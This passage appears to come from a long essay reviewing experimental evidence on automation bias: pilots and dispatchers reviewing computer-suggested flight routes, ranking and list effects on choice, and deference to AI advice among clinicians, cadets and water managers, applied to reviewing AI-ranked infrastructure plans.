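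Pilots who could ask for a route did better without examining the winds more closely. Only three of the ten opened the wind display, yet nine went north, where the winds were better. The software looked for the shortest route, and Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a fuller account of the experiment, that the two directions were almost equally long. If the software chose on distance alone, it was partly luck that its route also had the better winds. A log of these decisions would show nine correct approvals, even though most of those pilots had not looked at the winds, the main reason to go north.

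### The poor suggestion

Case 3 was harder because storms were scattered over a large area between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and some rose well above the aircraft's maximum altitude. When set to allow no turbulence or precipitation, the software suggested an eastern route between two large, severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and the two could have merged while the aircraft was between them. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it classed a gap in the predicted rain as safe to fly through.

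If the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the software returned a better route to the west. The limits that sound most cautious therefore produced the more dangerous plan. Someone had to choose the default limits, as someone chooses the weights in a grid-planning tool, and that choice determined which route the third group saw first.

One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the poor eastern route, as did three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received it automatically. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group produced routes in more than one direction before they decided, so at least three of the four had looked at a real alternative rather than simply accepting the suggestion.

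One reviewer compared the summary figures for the computer's suggested route and the original before looking at any weather. He then drew his own western route and checked it for turbulence. The display showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and went back to the computer's. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer to go west.

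A pilot in the group that could ask for a route also found moderate turbulence on a western route. To fix this, he raised the altitude of the affected leg, compared several versions and kept the western route. The other pilot had discarded the plan because of the turbulence.

Layton and colleagues call this way of deciding "elimination by aspects", a term from the psychologist Amos Tversky. A person rejects an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the others. In Case 3, several pilots examined the western route more severely than the computer's plan. They rejected the western route on one criterion, found no other plausible alternative, and accepted the computer's suggestion without giving any sign that they had considered how uncertain the weather along it was.

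Pilots without a suggestion had no computer route to use instead when they disliked their own, and two of them made six attempts each before settling on one. Extra effort did not always lead to a good plan, however. One pilot in this group went east around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose each leg by which next point was farther from the nearest storm, never compared east with west, and so arrived at the computer's poor route on his own. He too said in the debriefing that the western route was clearly preferable.

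In Case 4, the tool made little difference. A single storm near Dallas was drifting slowly north-east. Passing north of it saved about 2 per cent of the fuel and three minutes, while passing south avoided the risk that the storm would move into the aircraft's path. Ten pilots went south, 17 went north, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Layton and colleagues suggest that the tool mattered less because there were fewer possible routes. There was also no correct answer. As with two Pareto-optimal grid plans, the northern and southern routes had different advantages, and experienced pilots disagreed about which mattered more.

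### Why drawing a plan changes what one notices

The authors consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for these results. They start instead with what each version of the tool led pilots to look at. Pilots who draw a route must choose it one leg at a time. In Case 1, the northern routes forked over South Dakota, where pilots could turn towards the destination or continue east for another leg. To choose, they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. This made them consider that the storm might not stay where the forecast put it.

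Eighteen of the 20 pilots with a route finder viewed the computer's route on the national map, often without displaying the jet routes. At that scale, the route clearly went round the storm. One pilot asked for a route, noted that it was shorter and left plenty of fuel, and accepted it. He had checked the plan against the limits he had given the software, but those limits did not cover uncertainty.

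The pilots' experiment therefore suggests that even reviewers who don't defer to the software may fail in the same cases it does, because a careful reader can still overlook what its summary leaves out. The software had no measure of how wrong the forecast might be, so pilots saw no figure on the screen that might have prompted them to consider it.

The experiment's designers expected that pilots who received suggestions would think less about uncertain weather, and they built Case 3 to test this. They did not foresee the same effect in Case 1. They later wrote that they had behaved like the pilots in the automatic group, because they had not thought through how uncertainty would affect a pilot drawing that route.

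The evidence for this account is largely what pilots said aloud, and a pilot who never mentioned the forecast's uncertainty may still have thought about it. Drawing a route leg by leg also gives a person more occasions to comment. The counts of displays that pilots opened offer little independent support. In Case 1, all ten pilots who drew routes displayed the jet routes, compared with five of those who received a suggestion, but this was one of 16 such comparisons. If the tool had no effect on which displays pilots opened, at least one of the 16 would still show a difference that large about one time in five. In the other three cases, eight or nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the jet routes.

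The experiment also cannot show whether the benefit came from drawing a route or from seeing the enlarged map. If it came from the map, a tool that automatically zoomed in on the riskiest part of its own suggestion might help as much as making the pilot draw, but it would not if the benefit came from pilots committing to a route of their own. This matters for infrastructure because a pilot can sketch a route in minutes, but nobody can sketch a city district or a national energy system in the time available for a review.

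Operators of the Dutch grid tool see the highest line loading for each plan and hour, a summary figure like the pilots' fuel and time. If they had to build the switching sequence step by step, they would look at the state of the grid after each switch, and might ask what would happen if the evening's solar or wind forecast were wrong. The account predicts that they have less occasion to do this when they compare finished plans in a table, though nobody has tested the prediction with the Dutch tool.

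### How far the numbers go

The central result of Case 3 is a difference between one pilot choosing poorly and four doing so. If the version of the tool had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about three times in ten. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, although they do for the choices in Cases 1 and 2. The data are compatible with the tool's suggestion having any effect from an 8-point reduction in poor choices to a 60-point increase. An experiment would need roughly 32 pilots in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

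Both accounts of the experiment make the result sound stronger than this. In their summary, Smith and colleagues attribute a fourfold increase in poor choices to one of the designs, which is correct but amounts to three extra pilots. Layton and colleagues end by stressing that a design could lead 40 per cent of the pilots to choose a poor plan. One pilot in ten chose the same plan without any suggestion, so the difference is 30 percentage points.

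Case 3 gives a firmer result on exploration. The counts of pilots who looked in more than one direction were five, three and nine, and differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (a probability of about 2 per cent). The comparison may overstate how much the automatic group explored, because its pilots began with one route already on the screen and may have needed to produce only one more to count, while a pilot who drew his own had to produce two. Still, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group produced an alternative to the computer's plan.

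The pilots who drew their own routes were not shown the eastern and western routes to choose from, so they were also not quite a blind baseline. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of knowing the computer's preference with the effect of having to produce a plan. With only ten pilots in each group, results from the middle version of the tool cannot separate these two effects.

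All the pilots saw the cases in the same order, so those in the automatic group had already received two good suggestions when the poor one came. That may have made them more willing to accept it. In ordinary work, a reviewer might see hundreds of good plans before a bad one, which could make the effect stronger. But the pilots in the experiment worked alone on a computer exercise, while pilots in a real cockpit risk their own lives on the route, and a dispatcher and air traffic controllers would also see the change.

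The age of the Case 3 software matters less than one might expect, because its fault was that it scored plans as though the forecast were certain to come true. Grid tools that score switching plans against a single day's forecast have the same fault. Today's route planners are far more capable than the Case 3 program, which ran on an early-1990s Macintosh, but a faster search does not correct this fault.

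Taken at face value, the counts also allow a rough comparison of the suggestion's benefits and harms. In Case 2, the suggestion moved about 40 choices in 100 to a route that saved 3 per cent of the fuel and eight minutes. In Case 3, it moved about 30 in 100 to a route between two severe storms. If one flight in 100 resembled Case 3 and the rest resembled Case 2, the suggestion would do more good than harm as long as the harm from each additional poor choice was less than about 132 times the ordinary saving, or about four flights' worth of fuel and nearly 18 hours of delay. A rough ride does less harm than that, and a serious accident does far more. An airline could reasonably want the suggestions and still worry about how its pilots reviewed them.

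### Airline dispatchers and brittle software

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes how the same team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan and follow flights from an airline's operations centre and share responsibility for each flight with the captain. Their work is closer than a pilot's to that of a grid operator or planning officer, because they handle many plans from a desk and don't travel on the flights.

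Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, draw on both groups, 57 people in all. They call software brittle if it works well in the situations its designers foresaw but can fail in others. They describe the usual safeguard as keeping a person in the loop to make the final decision, and conclude that how well this works depends heavily on what the software does beforehand. A recommendation that appears while people are still working out the problem for themselves can influence how they assess both the situation and the alternatives.

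Including dispatchers as well as pilots makes it less likely that the result reflects a habit peculiar to pilots. It does less to rule out other explanations, because the dispatchers used the same software on the same flights. Also, only about nine of the 27 dispatchers used each of the three versions of the tool, so any single comparison among dispatchers is as fragile as the pilots' comparison of one against four.

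The emphasis on timing fits the pilots' results. Pilots who received a route at the start could compare everything else with it, and the pilot in Case 3 who later regretted his choice made that comparison before looking at the weather. But no version of the tool withheld its suggestion until the pilot had formed a view, so the experiments cannot show how much a delay would have helped.

Working dispatchers seem to have deferred less to the computer in a more recent trial. Alaska Airlines tried a program called Flyways, which suggests new routes as fresh data come in, for six months from mid-2020. According to Aerospace America, the airline's dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions. That is lower than the share of pilots in the automatic group who accepted even the poor route in Case 3.

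The experiment and the airline differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Every flight in the experiment had a storm in its way, so keeping the original route was seldom attractive and the computer's suggestion was the easiest alternative. An Alaska dispatcher usually had a workable route already, and accepting the suggestion meant changing it. If people tend to fall back on whatever plan is already in front of them, this would raise the agreement rate in the experiment and lower it at the airline.

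The 32 per cent doesn't show that the dispatchers judged the suggestions independently, either. They may have known of weather or restricted airspace that made a suggestion unsuitable, or they may have preferred routes they had used before. The article mentions that people tend to stick with familiar routes. Flyways prompts dispatchers to say why they dismiss a suggestion, and their answers could help to separate these explanations. To find automation bias, an airline would also have to ask dispatchers why they accept suggestions.

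### Later studies of planning with automation

Later studies of similar tasks have often not measured whether people catch a bad plan. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had participants follow flights from a ground station with and without features meant to make the automation a better teammate. The participants preferred the station with those features and reported that it helped them keep up with the work. Their preference is weak evidence of how well they reviewed plans. The pilots in the 1994 experiment also liked their tool, and one praised it because using it was "like delegating responsibility".

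If producing a plan changes what people notice, it also matters whether reviewers can still produce one after months of only approving them. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* reports an experiment in which all participants planned a flight by hand, then completed three practice sessions in one of three groups. One group continued by hand, one alternated between manual planning and automation, and one used only automation. Everyone then planned by hand again. Sessions were two weeks apart, so the automation-only group had gone eight weeks without manual planning. Its performance had fallen the most, and it had the highest workload.

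Participants used the computer for only three sessions, so lack of practice probably explains much of the decline. The experiment had no comparison group that did no planning in the meantime, so it can't show whether using automation is any worse than taking a break. It also tested how well people make plans, not how well they review them, and someone who has become slow at drawing routes may still recognise a bad one. But when every option on the list is flawed, a reviewer has to amend one, which requires the planning skill that declined.

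## Do the order and number of alternatives steer the choice?

The pilots in the flight-planning experiment saw one suggested route, whereas a reviewer of AI-ranked plans sees several. The list can affect the reviewer's choice through which plan comes first, which plans are included, and how many and how varied they are.

Software normally puts better options nearer the top, so ordinary records cannot show how much position itself affects choice. Measuring that effect requires randomising the order. In a field experiment on a platform for short-term work, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. The experiment did not randomise the order within each list, so the sixteenth may have been a worse match.

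### Being placed first

Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches on Expedia, an online travel agency, from late 2012 and early 2013. Expedia listed the hotels in random order in about a third of the searches and used its normal ranking by relevance in the rest. On the random lists, people clicked on hotels in the first five places about 6 percentage points more often than on similar hotels in twenty-first place or below. This is a large difference, because people clicked on the average hotel on these lists only about 4 per cent of the time.

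Once people had opened a hotel's page, its position in the list no longer seemed to affect whether they booked it. They booked about 7 per cent of the hotels they opened, wherever those appeared in the random list, and the margin of error on the difference between top and bottom is about half a percentage point. Under Expedia's normal ranking, people were also more likely to book the top hotels once they had opened them, presumably because those hotels were better matches. The data are incomplete because Expedia released only searches with at least one click. People who clicked on a hotel far down the list may also have had a special reason to, which could hide a small preference for the top.

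Ursu also tested why people favour the top of the list. Expedia often reserved certain positions, such as the fifth, to advertise unnamed hotels at a discount. An advertisement in fifth place pushes the next hotel down one position without changing its rank among the hotels. People clicked less on hotels moved down this way, which suggests that they stopped early because looking further takes effort, not because they thought the lower hotels were worse. In the journal version, Ursu (2018) estimates the average effect of position at $1.92, less than earlier estimates that did not use shuffled lists.

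If effort is the main cause, a reviewer who opens every plan should avoid most of the effect. But it may be unrealistic to expect this, because opening 25 plans and spending two minutes on each load table would take 50 minutes.

Professionals also favour the top of a list. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails a list of new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First*, studied a period when the order was effectively random. The first paper received 33 per cent more views, about 30 per cent more downloads and 27 per cent more citations. The lists averaged 20 papers, which is about the length of the Dutch grid tool's shortlist of plans. Some evidence suggested that the advantage was larger on longer lists and smaller in summer, when readers may be less busy. Feenberg and colleagues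 think the most likely explanation is that readers short of time skim the first few titles.

Subscribers could open as many papers as they liked and did not have to justify their choices. A reviewer who signs a switching plan has more reason to read past the first few options. The experiments on shoppers and readers show that order can direct attention, even among experts, but they do not measure how large the effect is for someone who is accountable for the choice.

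Choosing from ranked job candidates is a closer comparison, because the person has to make a choice. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, had 1,079 online participants pick four candidates from ten, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the hiring platform's ranking had put most of the women in the lower half. Averaged over the three jobs, women received about 16 per cent of first choices with the platform's order and about 23 per cent with a random order. Their share of all four choices rose much less, from about 27 to 30 per cent. The order therefore affected first choices most, which is relevant here because a reviewer normally approves a single plan.

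All ten candidates were on one page, so the effort of scrolling cannot explain this result. Participants were also told that the algorithm had analysed full résumés they could not see, which gave them a sensible reason to trust its order. Plan reviewers are often in the same position, because the software has run calculations they cannot repeat. More time would help reviewers who stop reading early more than those who take a high rank as evidence of quality.

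People seem to notice when a ranking serves someone else's interests. Schleef (2026) measured participants' preferences, then had personalised algorithms recommend options. Participants chose lower-ranked options when the algorithm was biased than when it served only their own preferences, so they partly resisted the bias. But the options they chose under the biased algorithm still had lower expected value. Something similar may happen to a reviewer whose software uses weights the reviewer would not have chosen.

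The order in which people see sources of information also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on product ratings, AI summaries influenced participants more when they appeared before other users' reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. The flight-planning experiments did not settle whether a later suggestion would have swayed the pilots less, but this result makes that more plausible. The product-rating experiment does not show that seeing the summary later led to better decisions.

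Having a second AI system read the list might reduce these effects but not remove them. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared human data with 7,000 shopping sessions by agents built on five language models. The agents searched more widely than people and the ranking affected them less. Like people, though, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, and they were least likely to inspect those in the middle.

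### Being on the list at all

Reviewers can choose a plan that is not on the list only if they think of it and can draw it up themselves. In medicine, researchers can isolate the effect of such an omission by giving doctors a list of possible diagnoses that leaves out the right one.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021), 90 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students also received an unranked, alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. Students were right 49 per cent of the time without a list, 75 per cent with a list that contained the correct diagnosis, and 43 per cent with a list that lacked it. The gain was clear, but the six-point loss could easily have arisen by chance.

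The incomplete list may have affected confidence more than accuracy. On a scale from 10 to 100, confidence averaged 59 among students without a list and 68 among those with an incomplete list, even though the researchers had warned the second group that the right answer might be missing. Part of this difference probably arose because students with a list also had to write down the diagnoses they were considering. A group that did so without a list averaged 65.

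In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 physicians read 16 cases and wrote down up to three diagnoses for each within two minutes. Half of them saw a list of ten diagnoses suggested by an AI. Of the diagnoses these physicians wrote down, 70 per cent matched something on the list, compared with 55 per cent for the physicians who had not seen it. Seeing the list therefore seems to have led physicians to replace about a third of the diagnoses that would otherwise have fallen outside it with diagnoses from it.

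In the half of cases where the AI's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the gap between the groups was again about 15 points. Physicians who saw the list were less likely to match it in these cases, so they had some sense of when it was wrong, but 56 per cent of their diagnoses still came from it. Among the most senior physicians, the gap was less than 10 points and not statistically significant. Most of them said they formed their own diagnoses before checking the list, whereas most interns said they read the list first. These figures are less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the analysis treated 975 diagnoses as independent when only 22 people made them.

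Reviewers who see their own favourite on the list may also be less inclined to think further. In one experiment in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians changed their first diagnosis more often when the suggestions left out the most likely diagnosis than when they included it. Neither group differed clearly from physicians who received no suggestions, so the evidence is weak.

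None of these experiments involved infrastructure, but the list probably influences the choice more there, because adding an option takes much more work. A physician can add a missing diagnosis by writing a few words, while a grid operator or planning officer would have to produce and test a whole plan.

A shorter list can nevertheless help. In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, Häubl and Trifts (2000) tested one tool that screened products for shoppers and another that compared chosen products side by side in a table. The table led shoppers to consider fewer but better products, and the results suggested that such tools could help people make better decisions with less effort.

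Part of that benefit may not apply to Pareto-optimal plans. In a shop, a good tool can remove products that are worse than another in every respect. A Pareto-optimal set contains no such plans, so shortening it removes plans that someone with different priorities could reasonably want.

It is also unclear what people do with the effort they save. Todd's doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, set out two hypotheses: that people use a decision aid to make the best decision they can, or that they use it to spare themselves work. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, noted that studies of actual use had not supported the view of designers, who had traditionally assumed the first and expected people with more computing power to analyse problems in more depth and decide better.

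The shoppers' results fit the second hypothesis, and spending less effort did them no harm because the tools did useful work for them. A reviewer who spends less effort because the software has compared the loads may also decide well, as long as they spend some of the time saved on what the scores leave out.

### Several plans or one recommendation

Designers sometimes offer several plans in the hope of protecting the reviewer's judgement. This is reasonable, because a reviewer given a single recommendation can only ask whether it is acceptable. A plan that leaves one power line close to its limit may look fine until the reviewer sees another that relieves the line with one extra switch.

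Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further and proposes what he calls evaluative AI, which need not recommend anything. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which options to examine and when. For each one, the software supplies evidence for and against it, or evidence that favours it over a particular rival. For example, a grid operator might pick a plan that splits a substation, and the software would list the hours when the split relieves a busy line and the failures that would overload another line.

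Tests of the idea have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared this approach with ordinary recommendations and with explanations alone. People who received evidence for and against each option decided more accurately than those who received recommendations. They followed bad advice less often, but also rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), which tested a version that showed the evidence only on request, found no significant improvement. Participants made little use of the evidence, which limited how much it could help them.

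In the more favourable study, participants concentrated more on the software's evidence than on their own background knowledge. That may help a novice, but it is a concern for plan review because an experienced operator often has background knowledge that the software lacks. The software's balanced list of pros and cons could draw attention away from that knowledge.

Several plans also give little real choice if they are nearly the same. If four of five plans split the same substation at slightly different times, a reviewer who picked at random would split that substation 80 per cent of the time. That solution has an advantage even if the list is in random order and shows no scores, because the software happened to find more versions of it. The Dutch tool groups plans by substation, which guards against this.

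The length of a list can also change how people judge the options on it. *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations* (Barnea, 2026) found that people judge a ranked option mainly by its distance from the top. In an example from Bocconi University, an option ranked second out of eight seems better than one ranked fourth out of 16, although their relative positions are the same. A developer who doubles the number of plans on a list may therefore make a sound alternative look weaker. The effect shrank when the display drew attention to how many options ranked below the one being judged.

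A list with a highlighted winner may work much like a single recommendation. The participants who chose job candidates could see all ten, yet the order still clearly affected whom they picked first. Reviewers who are offered more plans can compare them, but may not do so.

### How water managers chose from Pareto-optimal plans

*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many methods for visualising Pareto-optimal plans, finding patterns among them and exploring their uncertainty. There is less evidence on what professionals do with such displays. Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling (2019), in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, knew of no earlier study that had formally asked practitioners to work with trade-offs produced by such algorithms.

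Their workshop provides direct evidence on infrastructure plans, although the plans were unranked and the water utility was fictional. Nine managers and technical staff from six real utilities took part. Each plan combined some of 13 measures, such as enlarging a reservoir, buying water rights or encouraging conservation. The software had found about 1,000 Pareto-optimal plans for each climate scenario, and the researchers picked 20 of them by hand to show a wide range of trade-offs. In each exercise, participants had 10 to 15 minutes to explore the plans on a laptop and choose two for further study.

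With no ranking to follow, the managers used their own priorities. In the first exercise, which showed two objectives, five managers weighted them equally, two looked for the point where a sacrifice on one objective stopped being worth the gain on the other, and two put one objective first. The second exercise showed the same 20 plans with scores on two more objectives. Two managers kept both of their choices, three kept one, and four replaced both. Either the extra scores or a second look at the plans apparently caused these changes. Whoever decides which objectives to display can therefore influence the result without ranking the plans.

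The table shows how widely the choices spread. Nine managers choosing two plans each made 18 choices in every exercise.

| Exercise | Objectives shown | Plans on the list | Different plans chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Historical climate | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | Same as exercise 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 °C warmer | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 °C warmer | 12 |
| 5 | 5, in two sets of climate conditions | Same as exercise 4 | 12 |

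Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling conclude that the managers' choices diverged as they received more information, but the figures support this only weakly. When managers saw the same plans with more information, the number of different choices fell from seven to five in one case and stayed at 12 in the other. The number rose only when the list of plans and the climate changed as well.

If the managers had picked at random, they would have chosen about 12 different plans on average. The spread of choices in the last two exercises is therefore not enough to tell considered judgement from guesswork, but the managers' reasons are. In exercise 4, no plan met the utility's limit on years with water restrictions without doing much worse on other objectives. Three managers kept to the limit. Four accepted one or two extra years of restrictions in return for gains on other objectives, and thought the trade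 could start a discussion with their boards. The other two accepted nine years, almost twice the limit, because they expected that people in such a warm climate would have given up their lawns. The managers disagreed about values and about the future, which no ranking could have settled.

In the first two exercises, by contrast, the managers agreed far more than expected by chance, although nobody had told them which plan was best. No second group saw the same 20 plans in order of score, so the workshop cannot show how much a ranking would have added to this agreement.

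All the managers judged plans mainly by their scores. Only three or four of the nine considered the measures in a plan during the first three exercises, but seven did in the fourth. One manager said that utilities normally choose a set of measures first and then model the results. Another warned that someone who picks on performance alone will choose plans they would have rejected after looking at the measures.

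Reading a plan's contents sometimes revealed a problem that its scores did not. One manager, who wanted to minimize new storage, noticed that some plans with good scores relied on small amounts of storage in several places, which could be hard to carry out. Another, whose utility had used similar software, said that some of its surprising results taught staff something new about their system, while others came from errors in the model. To tell which were which, the utility needed people who knew the system and the individual projects to go through the plans.

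## Who defers to AI advice, and under what conditions?

The Colorado water managers received no recommendation, but in most experiments on deference, people look at a case, see a single suggestion from an AI, and accept or change it. These tasks are much simpler than choosing among switching plans or district layouts. But the researchers know which suggestions are wrong, and they can vary one condition at a time, such as the time allowed or the effort needed to correct an error.

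### The effort of correcting an error

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and scored only the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

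Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group flagged fewer figures, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. Neither group did very well, since a person who marked every figure wrong would have scored 57 per cent.

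The extra step therefore made people more accepting without making them less accurate overall. That could still be a problem in plan review, because approving a switching plan that overloads a line usually does far more harm than rejecting a sound one. Correcting the AI also takes more effort in plan review. A worker in the experiment had to type a number, whereas a grid operator who finds every listed plan unacceptable has to devise another. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag problems and another fix them.

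Attitudes to AI also predicted performance, and did so better than age, sex or ethnicity. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier, and those with less favourable views were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, although they rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may simply have been more careful readers.

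The kind of error affected how many errors participants caught much more than the extra step did. They caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that were in the right place but broke one of the rules for what to count. Many may have missed these errors because they did not understand the rules, not because they trusted the AI. No group did the task without suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

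Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or incorrectly, so timing records would not have shown which reviewers were careless.

### Pathologists under time pressure

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tested working experts and recorded their estimates without the AI. It also separated automation bias from anchoring, which most studies do not distinguish. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, and both the AI's estimate and the expert's final answer were on the wrong side. They measured anchoring as the weight the experts gave to the AI's number, whether or not their estimates crossed the threshold.

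Suppose 30 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert who first says 35, sees an AI estimate of 15 and settles on 22 has made an error of the first kind. If the true figure is 60 and the expert moves from 65 to 55 after seeing an AI estimate of 45, the estimate has influenced the expert about as much, but the patient gets the same test as they would have under the expert's first answer.

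The experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct answers overturned by a wrong AI estimate | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

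The experts relied more on the AI under the countdown, but they did not show automation bias more often. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the bias became more severe, because the average error in the overturned cases was larger. With only 19 cases in each condition, though, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

Relying on the AI may also have been sensible. Hurrying made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate, and they lost much less accuracy with the AI, although they always did the aided round second and may have benefited from practice. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average but did not clearly improve the decisions that depended on them. Experts crossed the threshold to the AI's side 67 times, and 38 of those moves turned a right answer into a wrong one.

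More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, people with under five years in the field and people with over 15 differed by about 0.18. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Experts who felt sure of their unaided answers tended to rely on the AI slightly less. Those who felt sure of their aided answers had relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence after seeing a recommendation may come more from agreeing with the software than from checking it.

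### Military cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Both groups had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

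In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less averse to algorithms.

The 45 per cent is probably misleading, because the percentages seem to include people who were right from the start and received advice that agreed with them, so they had nothing to change. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The reported total is 1,592. It should have been about half as large if it included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

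A separate analysis used only the rounds with wrong advice, so it gives a better estimate of how often each group gave in to a bad suggestion. Cadets followed the wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

Military training is one possible reason for the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The survey dates may also matter, because the public took it in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people became familiar with AI chatbots in between.

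The cadets also changed more of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public changed about 12 per cent in both cases. A reviewer who is more cautious with a newly installed planning tool than with a proven one is doing what the cadets did.

### Evidence against a general tendency to defer

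Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference in either group. Earlier findings were mixed. A 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Beck and colleagues cite, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperform humans. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

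Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms in public-sector decisions, in three experiments published in 2023 with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made a decision about a teacher's employment. They saw a prediction of the teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

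Comparing an algorithm with a human expert shows whether people give more weight to the algorithm's advice, but not whether the advice influenced their judgement, because they may have deferred to both advisers equally. For plan review, a comparison with reviewers who see no advice would be more useful, since the alternative to software is seldom a second expert with the same ranked list.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's name. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than if the name was Dutch, even when the scores were similar. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype they hold. The pattern was similar for algorithmic and human advice. The pattern did not reappear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants soon after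 a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. It describes a study by Selten and colleagues that gave 124 police officers recommendations about burglaries, robberies and stabbings. The officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement and to doubt those that did not. Another study in the review found a similar pattern in mental health diagnosis.

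Romeo and Conti are not persuaded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, can replace automation bias as the explanation for why people defer to AI advice. They cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice lower when it came from an AI but still relied on it. People who say they distrust software may therefore still follow its advice.

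A planning officer who assumes that a poor district can take another bus depot may readily approve a software-generated plan that puts one there, but examine a plan for a wealthier district much more closely. The officer would appear independent because they rejected some of the software's plans, but they would be approving others because those plans matched their own prejudice.

### Expertise, workload and accountability

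Almost everyone agrees that expertise in the task gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time, and even the most experienced were correct only 46 per cent of the time.

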